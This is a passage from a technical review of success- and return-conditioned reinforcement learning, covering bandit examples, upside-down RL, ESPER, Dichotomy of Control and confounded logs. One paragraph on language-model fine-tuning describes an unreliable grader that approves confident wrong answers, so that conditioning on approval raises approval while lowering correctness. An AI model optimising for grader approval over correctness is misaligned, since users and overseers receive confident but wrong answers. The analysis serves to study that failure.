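Many reinforcement-learning methods improve a policy in limited steps. They estimate how much better a new policy would do in the states the old one visited, and they maximise that estimate while keeping the new policy close to the old one. The limit is called a trust region because the estimate is only trustworthy near the old policy. TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, work this way.

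Russo shows that success conditioning solves a problem of the same type exactly, even though its users never set one up:

- Maximise Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)].
- Keep Σ_s d₊(s) χ²(s) no larger than Σ_s d₊(s) I(s).

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the behaviour policy, d₊(s) is the expected number in its successful episodes, χ²(s) is the divergence between the new and old policies at s, and I(s) is the action-influence. The records determine the size of the trust region through the action-influence, whereas in TRPO the user chooses it.

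A limit on chi-squared divergence tightly restricts how much a new policy can raise the probability of rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, a limit of 1 allows the new policy to take it about 1% of the time. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old, a more common measure, allows about 15%. Success conditioning is often even stricter. Because no success rate exceeds 1, the update can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V, where V is the behaviour policy's success rate. If half of all episodes succeed, even an action that always succeeds goes only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

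### A bandit that barely improves

Russo illustrates the downside of this caution with a two-armed bandit, a game with a single choice between two options. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

After success conditioning, the agent pulls the better arm with probability 0.505, and its success rate is

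0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The best policy would score 0.505, so one round closes only 1% of the gap. The identity gives the same gain. The success rates differ from their average by 0.005, so the action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, and a relative gain of 0.0001 on a rate of 0.5 is an absolute gain of 0.00005.

Repeating the procedure improves the policy slowly, because each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by only 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02. It takes about 110 rounds to reach a 90% chance of pulling the better arm, and about 230 to reach 99%. Someone who instead compared the two success rates would need roughly 20,000 pulls of each arm to distinguish the difference from chance, but could then switch to the better arm in one step.

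With limited data, the update can make the policy worse. In 10,000 pulls, about 5,000 would succeed, and the better arm's expected share of those successes is 50.5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. About one time in four, the worse arm would have more successes, and imitating them would slightly lower the success rate. Over repeated rounds, an action with no recorded successes also drops to probability zero and never comes back. Russo notes that progress could stall because success conditioning does not force exploration.

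The identity suggests a way to check for improvement without running the new policy. A developer can compare the old and new policies at the states in the successful records and measure how much the policy changed. A small change means that the improvement was also small. In practice, some of the change will be noise, and Russo leaves open how well the check works in real training.

### When success means a high return

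Many tasks have a return rather than a yes-or-no outcome. A common approach is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. The theorem then guarantees that the chance of exceeding the threshold won't fall, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the average return.

In the example with the guaranteed 10, the coin-tossing policy reached a return of 100 in 0.5% of cases. If only a return of 100 counts as success, conditioning on success makes the agent always gamble. This doubles the success rate to 1%, the highest any policy can achieve, but lowers the average payoff from 5.5 to 1. The same explanation applies to the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, where, with a target of 5, conditioning triples the chance of getting exactly 5 but lowers the average.

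Russo describes a way to define success so that the guarantee holds for the average return. The method rescales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The chance of success then equals the average rescaled return, so raising one raises the other. In this example, an episode with a return of 10 would count as a success 10% of the time.

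| What counts as success | Chance of taking the guaranteed 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (Before conditioning) | 50% | 5.5 |
| A return of 100 | 0% | 1 |
| A random label, with probability return/100 | 91% | 9.2 |
| A return of at least 10 | 99% | 9.9 |

The threshold of 10 beats the random labels, so a threshold isn't always a mistake. Russo gives a formula for the trade-off at a single state. Divide the gain in average return from using a threshold by the gain from using the random labels. The ratio is

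√(I_threshold / I_labels) × correlation

where each I is the action-influence under that definition of success, and the correlation compares the actions' success rates under the two definitions. A threshold of 10 separates the actions more sharply (100% against 1%, instead of 10% against 1%) and ranks them in the same order, so the ratio is 1.2. With a threshold of 100 the correlation is −1, and the ratio is −1.2.

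The random labels also have a weakness, because their effect depends on where the scale starts. If the designer allowed for returns as low as −1,000, the two actions would receive labels 91.8% and 91.0% of the time, and the agent would take the guaranteed 10 only 50.2% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, but the policy would barely change, as in the bandit.

Russo also gives an example with 100 arms and payoffs between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs tend to be close to 0 or close to 1. The agent starts by choosing uniformly, so it picks the good arm 1% of the time. In a rough calculation that assumes the other 99 arms have the same payoff distribution, this rises to 1.8% after conditioning on random labels and to 3% with a threshold of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.99 it falls to 0.2%, because the other arms exceed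 0.99 more often than the good arm does. The threshold starts to make the policy worse at roughly 0.97, well above the good arm's average.

### When records from several goals are pooled

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. They studied a version of upside-down reinforcement learning that repeats two steps. The agent acts on commands such as "reach this goal in this many steps". The program then relabels each stretch of behaviour with the goal it actually reached, pools the records, and trains a new policy on them. Although success is a yes-or-no event here, the method can start from the best policy and get worse.

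Their example is very small. An agent can try to go left or right, and it ends up on the side it tried for 60% of the time. Half of the commands are to reach the left and half are to reach the right. The best policy always tries for the commanded side and succeeds 60% of the time. A thousand episodes under that policy would look like this:

| Command | What the agent tried | Ended left | Ended right |
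|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the left | Left | 300 | 200 |
| Reach the right | Right | 200 | 300 |

After relabelling, all 500 episodes that ended on the left count as examples of how to reach the left. In 300 of them the agent tried for the left, and in the other 200 it tried for the right. So the new policy, when told to reach the left, tries for it only 60% of the time, and its success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

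Another round gives the same probabilities, so the policy stays at 52%. "Diverge" in the title means that the method fails to reach the best policy, and in this example it settles on a worse one.

Russo's theorem compares the new policy with the one that produced the pooled records. Once the program drops the original commands, the records match those of an agent that tried each side half the time and would reach either goal 50% of the time. Going from 50% to 52% is a relative gain of 4%, which equals the action-influence, (0.1 / 0.5)². So the theorem holds, but the loss from pooling is bigger than the gain from conditioning.

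In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) also describe the procedure as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. They give a different example with two tasks, in which the reward falls by 13%, and prove that in some environments repeated rounds keep making the policy worse. Averaging does the most harm when tasks share states but need different actions there, and little harm when the tasks call for similar actions or take the agent through different states.

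*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple way to avoid the problem, which is to train only on records that run to the end of the episode and reach the goal the agent was told to reach. The method then becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges to the best policy. In the example, this filter would leave 300 attempts to go left for the left command and 300 attempts to go right for the right command, so the best policy would stay as it was. Learning is slower, however, because the filter discards every attempt that reached some other goal.

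They also find that the unfiltered method does nearly as well as possible when the environment is close enough to deterministic. If the agent in the example reached its intended side 99% of the time, pooling would lower its success rate only from 99% to 98%. But they show that in some environments further from deterministic, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a large jump in the success rate. Their proofs cover environments with finitely many states and assume unlimited data.

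### Language models trained on their own successes

Developers often train a language model by having it produce many answers and fine-tuning it on the good ones. Russo's examples are the training of Meta's Llama models and STaR, a method that keeps the model's own explanations when they lead to correct answers. This training is success conditioning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

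Writing a token has only one possible result: the text gets one token longer. If the grader is also deterministic, exact success conditioning improves the policy far more than it did in the bandit. The new policy produces each complete answer as often as it appeared among the successes, and wrong answers never appeared there. So a model that solved a problem 20% of the time would solve it every time after one round. The bandit improved so little because most of its outcomes depended on luck, whereas here the outcome depends only on the tokens chosen.

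Real training falls short of this because the model only approximates the success-conditioned policy. Russo bounds the difference between their success rates by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess training loss summed over the whole answer. For a 500-token answer, an average excess of 0.001 per token gives a bound of 50 percentage points, so the bound is weak for long outputs. The training data also overrepresent easy problems. A problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, if it attempts both equally often.

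When a model uses tools or talks with users, its success again depends partly on luck. A web search may succeed because a site happened to be online, and a user may happen to supply a missing detail. Fine-tuning can teach the model to search or to ask, but as Russo points out, a policy that imitates successful actions can't recreate the luck that went with them. The model will therefore meet situations that were uncommon in its training examples, and the error bound grows by a factor that reflects this mismatch. Exact conditioning still can't lower the success rate, but it no longer guarantees success on every problem the model could sometimes solve.

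An unreliable grader is a bigger problem, because the guarantee applies to the grader's approval rate rather than to correctness. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but hesitant and half are wrong but confident, and the grader approves 60% of the hesitant ones and 80% of the confident ones. After exact conditioning on approval, the approval rate rises from 70% to 71%, while the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 43%. If the grader made random mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, they would only slow the improvement.

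Ordinary filtering avoids the pooling problem because it keeps only answers that succeeded at the task in their own prompt. The problem could return if developers relabelled failed attempts as successes at other tasks.

### Rare actions that got lucky

Agents that carry out long tasks often learn from small groups of attempts, so a single lucky success can strongly affect what they learn. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in GiGPO, a training method for language-model agents. GiGPO scores individual actions rather than imitating successes directly. It finds states that came up more than once in a group of attempts, and compares the return that followed each action with the average return from that state.

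In one of their examples, eight attempts pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.875, and GiGPO's formula gives each success a score of about 0.38 and the failure about −2.65. Action B therefore scores 0.38, while A averages −0.05. But B was tried only once, and it would have succeeded half the time even if its true success rate were only 50%. Filtering the same eight attempts would have a milder effect, raising B's share from one in eight to one in seven.

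Li and colleagues propose two corrections. The first moves each action's average return towards the overall average for the state, and moves it further when the action has few attempts. The second reduces the scores at states where most of the variation in returns is among attempts that took the same action. In this example, B's score falls almost entirely because of the second correction. The first has little effect because the method then rescales the averages to a standard spread, which leaves B with a score between 1 and 1.4 however far the averages moved. But the difference between A and B accounts for only 2% of the variation in returns, so the second correction cuts B's score to less than 0.03.

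They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 5.2 points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 7.3 points higher on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model the gains were smaller, from 90.8% to 91.9% on ALFWorld and from 72.4% to 74.7% on WebShop. They also report that states with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% of the repeated states during GiGPO's training, as the agent came to choose the same actions most of the time and the others only occasionally. That count includes states where the rare action really was better, so it measures how often the bias could arise.

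## How can luck be removed from what a model is conditioned on?

Counting episodes as successes at random, in proportion to their returns, stops luck from reversing a ranking, but the agent still sometimes chooses the worse action. In the example with the guaranteed 10, it gambled 9% of the time. Several groups have instead kept the decision transformer's training method but replaced the return an episode happened to earn with a label that doesn't depend on luck.

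Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, state the principle behind these methods. A policy should maximise over what it controls, which is its own actions, and average over what it doesn't control. They illustrate this with the same two options, a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Asking for the highest return in the log treats the result of the gamble as one more thing to choose:

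- Maximising over actions and results: max(10, 100, 0) = 100
- Maximising over actions, averaging over results: max(10, 0.01 × 100) = 10

The agent can choose whether to gamble but not whether to win, so the most it can expect is 10.

### When a goal can be reached reliably

Paster and colleagues worked out which labels are safe to condition on. Let I(τ) be any label computed from a whole episode τ, such as its return or its final state. A model learns to imitate the logged actions, given the history so far and the label, and the user then asks for a label z. They call z "consistently achievable" if the model's own episodes always end up with the label z. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It states that a label z found in the log is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

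p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

Both sides of the equation are frequencies in the log. The equation means that the label doesn't help predict the next state if you already know the episode so far, including the latest action.

In the gambling game, the return fails this test. The action a1 normally wins half the time, but it won in every episode where it returned 1, so the return reveals the result of the bet. A label that records only the chosen action passes, as does any label in a deterministic environment, because the history and the action determine the next state.

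To see why the condition is enough, write the probability of an episode as a product of action factors and state factors:

P(τ) = Π π(a_t | history, z) × Π p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t)

The model copies the log, so each action factor equals the frequency of that action among the logged episodes with label z. The environment supplies the state factors, and the condition makes them equal to the frequencies of next states among the same episodes. The product is therefore the frequency of τ among these episodes, so the model reproduces a set of episodes that all have label z.

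The "only if" half of the theorem seems wrong as stated. Suppose an agent's first move leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and pressing a button in either room earns 1. The behaviour policy pressed it 90% of the time in room A and 10% of the time in room B. A model that conditions on a return of 1 always presses the button, so it reaches its goal every time. Yet 90% of the logged episodes that returned 1 passed through room A, compared with 50% of all episodes, so the label helps predict the next state. The published proof uses a fact about the new policy's episodes to draw a conclusion about the logged ones, which can have different frequencies. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than it needs to be.

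The model also has to remember the episode so far. An early draft of the theorem allowed a model that is given only the current state, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each 0 or 1, in an environment with no randomness. One label covers the sequences 00 and 11, and the other covers 01 and 10. When asked for the first label, a model without memory chooses each move at random, with equal probability, and gets the wrong label half of the time. A model with memory repeats its first move. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, but report that models without memory work well in practice.

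### How ESPER finds a label

In a three-action game, a person can write down a suitable label by hand. Larger tasks need a method that finds one, and Paster and colleagues designed ESPER for this. The name is short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It works in three phases:

1. Adversarial clustering. One network assigns each episode to a cluster, while a second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next state with the help of the cluster. The clustering network learns to make those predictions worse.
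2. Averaging. Another network learns the average return of the episodes in each cluster. In practice it does this for every step, so that each step gets an average for the rest of the episode.
3. Imitation. A decision transformer trains as usual, except that the cluster's average return takes the place of the observed return. The user then asks for a high average.

The loss for the clustering network has two parts:

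−β_act × log p(a_t | s_t, cluster) + β_adv × log p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t, cluster)

The weights β_act and β_adv set the balance between the two parts. The second part falls when the cluster doesn't help to predict the next state, which is the theorem's condition. The first part rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. Without it, every episode could go into one cluster, which would meet the condition perfectly, but the single average return would give the model no information about how to act.

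In the gambling game, the best result is one cluster per action, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. All 200 plays of a1 are now labeled −2.5, including the 100 that won. Only plays of a2 are labeled 1, so a model with a target of 1 always chooses a2. If the clustering network instead separated the winning plays of a1 from the losing ones, the dynamics model could predict the bet's outcome from the cluster, and the loss would rise.

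In a deterministic environment, the cluster can't improve the prediction of the next state, so only the first part of the loss has any effect. The best clustering then gives each episode its own cluster, which makes ESPER equivalent to ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking robots, ESPER's average score was 64 and the decision transformer's was 63, so the extra steps didn't hurt performance there.

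### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues built three stochastic tasks, each with a best possible score of 1. One was the gambling game, and another was Connect Four against the opponent that sometimes neglects the rightmost column, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Half of the logged Connect Four games came from a player that usually played optimally. The other half came from a player that dropped pieces only in the rightmost column, relying on the opponent not to block.

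They also used a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges equal tiles and a new tile appears at random after each move. The player scores 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. These games came from a mixture of a trained player and random moves.

The other competitor was conservative Q-learning, which learns action values but keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions that the log doesn't support.

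| Task | Logged steps | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.80 (disputed) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting results for the decision transformer in Connect Four. Its main table gives a score of 0.80, which would mean winning 90% of games if no games were drawn, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2 and equates this with winning 60%. The appendix repeats the tests with a simple network in place of the transformer, and return conditioning scored 0.24 in Connect Four. The simple network and the transformer scored within 0.03 of each other on the other two tasks, so the lower figure looks more likely, though the appendix doesn't confirm it. ESPER comes first with either figure, but the decision transformer beats conservative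 Q-learning at 0.80 and falls far behind it at 0.2.

ESPER also followed its targets more closely. In Connect Four it nearly always won or lost as the target specified, and in the game 2048 the user could set its success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. This is useful when nobody can try out several targets in the real environment. Unlike the decision transformer, ESPER came closer to its targets as the data grew.

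Paster and colleagues found more direct support for the theory in a separate check in the gambling game. They trained ESPER with many different settings, and agents did worse when their clusters improved the dynamics model's predictions.

ESPER's lead over conservative Q-learning is weaker evidence. Each score is the average of three training runs, and in 2048 the gap was 0.11, with standard deviations of 0.06 for ESPER and 0.09 for conservative Q-learning. ESPER's most important settings came from a separate search for each task, while conservative Q-learning used a public library's default implementation. ESPER also needs a reasonably good dynamics model, its adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings, and different runs can produce different clusters from the same log.

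### Dichotomy of Control

The method of Yang and colleagues replaces ESPER's clusters with a latent variable z, a list of numbers that a network computes from the next few steps of a logged episode (20 in most of their tests). The policy learns to predict the logged action from the history and z, under two constraints at every step:

- MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0
- MI(s_{t+1} ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

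MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. It is zero only if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For an agent that has already decided to gamble on the 1% chance of 100, z would carry about 0.08 bits of information about the reward if it recorded whether the gamble won, but none if it recorded only the decision to gamble. The constraints extend the condition in Theorem 2.1 from the next state to the reward.

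Earlier methods used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and is penalised for the detail it keeps. The penalty limits how much information z contains about the future, but not which kind. A heavy penalty removes so much information about the agent's actions that the policy can't learn varied behaviour, while a light one leaves information about luck in z. Yang and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" trade-off, and their constraints avoid it because they don't restrict information about actions.

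Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the environment's true probabilities, so they train a scoring network f to estimate it. The network sees the history, the action, z, and a pair made up of a reward and a next state. It learns to score the pair that really followed higher than random pairs from the log:

penalty = f(real pair, z, …) − log E[exp f(random pair, z, …)]

Machine-learning researchers call this contrastive learning. The scoring network f is trained to raise the penalty, and the network that produces z is trained to lower it. Any information about luck in z helps f identify the real pair, which raises the penalty. Without that information, f can use only the history and the action.

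A user can ask for a high return, but z is a list of numbers with no obvious high setting. The method therefore trains two more networks. One generates plausible values of z for a given starting state. The other, V(z), predicts the average return of the logged episodes that have that z. At run time, the program generates many values of z, picks the one with the highest V(z), and gives it to the policy. In the opening example, V would be 1 for a z that means gambling and 10 for a z that means taking the guaranteed 10, so the agent takes the 10 without anyone guessing the right target.

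Yang and colleagues prove that the policy will, on average, earn exactly V(z). This consistency guarantee makes three assumptions:

1. Rewards and next states follow each history and action as often in the log as they do in the environment.
2. The policy and V fit the log perfectly.
3. The mutual information is exactly zero.

The proof multiplies out the probability of an episode, as in Theorem 2.1, with extra factors for the rewards. The guarantee also holds for a policy without memory, provided that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. In the two-move counterexample, a policy without memory produces the wrong sequences, but it makes each move as often as in the logged episodes, so its average total reward is the same.

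A consistent policy can still be a bad one. If every logged player was poor, every z will have a low value, and Yang and colleagues accept that their method can't combine the good parts of different episodes. In practice, where the constraints become a penalty and the fit is imperfect, picking the z with the highest estimated value also favours estimates that are too high, including any still affected by luck.

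They tested the method in three settings, including the two-action game in which return conditioning fails whatever the target return. For this game they used 1,000 logged choices and values of ε, the chance that the good action fails, between 0.1 and 0.5. Return conditioning and imitating the successes again split evenly between the two actions, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score (0.9 when ε = 0.1) at every value of ε.

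In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a small icy grid and sometimes slips sideways. Yang and colleagues varied the chance of slipping and, at each level, logged 100 episodes from a trained player that made some of its moves at random. When 30% of moves were random, their method performed about as well as the decision transformer and the variational autoencoder. At 50%, it did best at every level of slipping. At 70%, it still performed reasonably well, while the other two were hardly better than imitating the log.

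They also added noise to the actions in four simulated robot tasks and to the rewards in a maze task. Both their method and the autoencoder generally did better than the decision transformer, and their method's advantage was clearest on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. They gave the autoencoder the best of three penalty weights but used a single weight for their own method. But they didn't compare their method with ESPER or any method that learns action values, so these tests don't show which repair is best.

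Their other criticisms of ESPER are theoretical. One is that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, since its dynamics model predicts only the next state. This may matter less than it seems, because the clustering network in ESPER's published pseudocode receives only states and actions, so luck in the reward can't affect the clusters unless it also shows up in the states or actions.

They also point out that ESPER still conditions on a number, so if two quite different behaviours have the same average return, the policy learns a blend of them. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or right, and both routes average 5. A policy that learns the average steering angle for a target of 5 will drive into the pillar. A policy that samples its actions and remembers what it did can avoid this by sticking to the side it started on.

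### Replacing returns with action values

An action value Q(s, a) is an average over all the chance events that could follow the action, so it can serve directly as the label. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, credit this approach to the Q-learning decision transformer of Yamagata and colleagues. That method learns action values from the log, replaces the observed returns with labels based on those values, and trains a decision transformer on the new labels.

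Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, instead use the advantage, the action value minus the average value of the state. In the opening example, the coin-tossing behaviour policy averages 5.5. Every gamble gets the label 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, whether it won or lost, and every guaranteed 10 gets 10 − 5.5 = +4.5. A separate network estimates the largest advantage available in each state, and the policy conditions on that estimate.

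A second formula, generalised advantage estimation, is meant for tasks where rewards are rare and action values are hard to learn. It uses the reward and next state that actually occurred, so a winning gamble would get the label 100 − 5.5 = 94.5, which includes luck. Relabelling therefore removes luck only if the label is an average over possible outcomes.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, ran into the same trap in games against an opponent. An earlier method, ARDT, labels each action with the best return the agent could get if the opponent played its best replies. This corrects for weak opponents in the log, but it assumes that nothing else is random. In one of their games, the agent can take a certain 8 or make a risky move. After the risky move, the opponent has two replies:

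- One reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 90% and to a state worth 15 with probability 10%.
- The other reply always leads to the state worth 15.

The opponent picks the reply that is worse for the agent, so the risky move is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, and the agent should take the move worth 8. ARDT's formula uses the best return that can follow each reply. Taken literally, it gives 15 for both replies, so it values the risky move at 15. Tang and colleagues propose CART, which averages over chance before working out the opponent's best reply, and gets 6. They trained on 100,000 episodes of random play and tested against an opponent that played perfectly. Over five small artificial games, CART had a better average worst-case return than ARDT or a plain decision transformer.

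Some newer methods improve return conditioning without removing luck. Liu and colleagues condition on the best return that any logged episode achieved from the current state. This lets the agent switch to a better episode partway through without dynamic programming. But in the opening example, the best logged return from the start is 100, so the agent would gamble every time.

Other methods keep the observed returns as labels and use action values as a guide. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that many return-conditioned models barely respond to their targets. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, several behaved almost the same whatever the target. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains a policy and an action-value network together. It randomly nudges the target up or down and penalises the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower value,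 or a lower target to one with a higher value.

Across nine datasets, the return Q-ALIGN DT delivered typically differed from the return the user asked for by 9 points, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The typical gap for the decision transformer was 21 points. Another method, RADT, followed its targets more closely than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the nine datasets. These results don't show how Q-ALIGN DT handles luck, because the tests used standard robot and maze tasks without added randomness. In those tasks, the gap mostly reflects how well a network uses its target.

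In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes several actions at each step, each based on a different length of recent history. It discards proposals from any length that has recently led to poor predictions of the next state, and uses an action-value network only to choose among the rest. This keeps the network from scoring actions based on unfamiliar histories. The tests also used D4RL, so they don't show whether the filter can distinguish an unfamiliar history from a run of bad luck.

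### What conditioning adds to a value function

An agent with good estimates of the action values could take the action with the highest value. Turning the estimates into labels and training a second model to imitate the labelled actions seems unnecessary.

The case against the detour is that the action values do the real work. They correct the preference for a high upper tail that, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a high target return creates in stochastic environments. Yang and Zhang come close to conceding the point in a theorem of their own. If the log covers every action, they show, Q-ALIGN DT ends up choosing the action with the highest value as the target grows without limit. (The penalty alone can't bring this about, since a policy that ignored its target would never incur it.)

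Action values also make better use of incomplete records. Calculating a return requires the whole episode, while a value network can learn from separate steps. When Gao and colleagues cut logged episodes into chunks, the decision transformer performed much worse. Another advantage is that dynamic programming can combine good steps from different episodes.

Supporters of conditioning usually argue first that supervised learning is stable. It avoids what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the deadly triad, in which a network learns from its own estimates using data from a different policy. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control keep at least part of this stability because neither uses dynamic programming. However, both train networks against each other, which creates other difficulties. Methods that need accurate action values before they can label any data lose most of the benefit.

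A better argument for those methods is that imitation limits the damage from errors in the estimated values. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will favor actions whose values are overestimated, and these are often actions that the log hardly covers. A policy that also has to resemble the log is less exposed to such errors.

The D4RL results that Yang and Zhang report fit this argument. Over the nine datasets, a plain decision transformer averaged 76, and two methods based on action values, IQL and TD3+BC, averaged 77 and 75. QT, which trains a transformer both to imitate the log and to raise the action value, averaged 90, and Q-ALIGN DT averaged 95. However, the comparison leaves out ReBRAC, a later version of TD3+BC that Gautam and colleagues describe as a strong baseline. IQL and TD3+BC also stay close to the log, so some of the gain over them may come from the transformer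 or from tuning.

Conditioning also lets a user choose between different behaviours, including ones that earn less than the maximum return, while an agent that maximises value has only one way of behaving. Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT on ordinary HalfCheetah data, where faster running mostly earns a higher return, and then tested it at particular target speeds by changing only the target return. It scored −142, where 0 would be perfect, compared with −765 for the decision transformer and −825 for QT. Prompt-DT scored −39, but it had trained on the speed task itself and saw short expert demonstrations.

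If the user only wants the highest average return and trusts the action values, conditioning does little more than keep the policy close to the logged data, which simpler methods can also do. Conditioning is more useful when the user wants to choose a level of performance, or when the action values are too unreliable to maximise directly.

### Which repairs faced real randomness

Many of these methods are claimed to handle luck better than a decision transformer does, but only some of them have been tested on tasks where luck affects the outcome.

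| Method | What the policy conditions on | Tests with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | Gambling, Connect Four, 2048 |
| Dichotomy of Control | Latent variable without information about luck | Two-action game, FrozenLake, noisy robot and maze tasks |
| ACT | Advantage | Benchmarks with stochastic dynamics |
| CART | Value against the opponent's best reply | Five small artificial games |
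| Q-ALIGN DT | Observed return, with action values as a guide | None |
| Trust Guided Decision Transformer | Observed return, with action values choosing among proposals | None |

None of these methods removes hidden confounding. Even the tests with randomness used games and simulations, where the log recorded everything that the behaviour policy used to choose its actions. Suppose the kidney-stone records left out the size of the stones. ESPER could group the patients by operation and label the groups with their success rates, 78% for open surgery and 83% for keyhole surgery. The clusters would pass its test, because once the operation is known, the cluster adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. A value network trained on the same records would learn the same two rates, and either method would choose keyhole surgery, which is the worse choice if stone size was the only confounder.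 The consistency guarantee for Dichotomy of Control wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the log matches the environment, which would be false here.

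## What goes wrong when the logs omit why an action was chosen?

In the kidney-stone example, keyhole surgery was a sign of small stones. If the records omit stone size, a model that predicts success from the operation relies on that sign. Once the hospital chooses operations by the model's ranking, the choice of operation no longer indicates stone size.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where this error reverses a ranking. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, but the records omit age. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are among the youngest 40%. Under treatment 1 the group that recovers is smaller, say the youngest 30%. (Park and Lee leave the difference open, and any difference produces the reversal.) For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

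| | Patients who got it | Of those, recovered | Recoveries if all 1,000 got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| Treatment 1 | 800 | 300 | 300 |

Treatment 0 is better but looks useless in the records, because the physician gave it only to older patients, whom neither treatment could help. Adding age to the records would reveal the problem but not solve it, since no younger patient received treatment 0.

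Let θ be whatever the earlier decision-maker knew that the records omit. When θ is a confounder, the conditional prediction weights each value of θ by P(θ | a, x), whereas the back-door formula weights it by P(θ | x).

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew in advance.

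Here θ is the number of the box with the prize. Half of the records show the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, and the other half show the same for box 2. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize was there:

P(θ = 1 | open 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model's prediction for box 1 follows from this:

P(prize | open 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | open 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | open 1) = 1

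By symmetry, the model also predicts a prize with certainty for box 2. Both predictions are correct for someone watching the expert. But an agent that doesn't know where the prize is learns nothing about its location by picking a box, so θ keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = 1/2

The disagreement disappears if the agent can see θ. Suppose it knows that the prize is in box 1. The chance of a prize is then 1 for box 1 and 0 for box 2, whether an expert or a coin toss picks the box, because the choice has nothing left to reveal. (The expert never opened the wrong box, so the agent would have to know the rules of the game to fill in the 0.)

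Each prediction gives the two boxes the same value, so the error is harmless until another option appears. If the agent could instead accept a 70% chance of the same prize, either box would rank above that option under the conditional prediction but below it under the interventional one. This can happen even with an imperfect expert. If the expert opened the right box 80% of the time, the conditional prediction would be 0.8, which is still above 0.7, but an uninformed agent's true chance would be 1/2.

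More records of the same kind can't correct the mistake. Suppose the host waits until the player has chosen a box, then always puts the prize in it. The records would be identical, but opening either box would now produce the prize. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the arrow between θ and the action. To choose between the two predictions, the analyst has to know whether the prize was placed before or after the player chose.

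*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a financial example with the same structure. A trader with private information buys before a price rises and sells before it falls, so every recorded trade made money. A model trained on those trades, but without the private information, buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way.

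### When a model learns from its own actions

In a longer task, a model usually reads its own earlier actions as part of the history. It learned from histories in which an expert chose every action, so it can mistake its own guess for an expert's informed choice.

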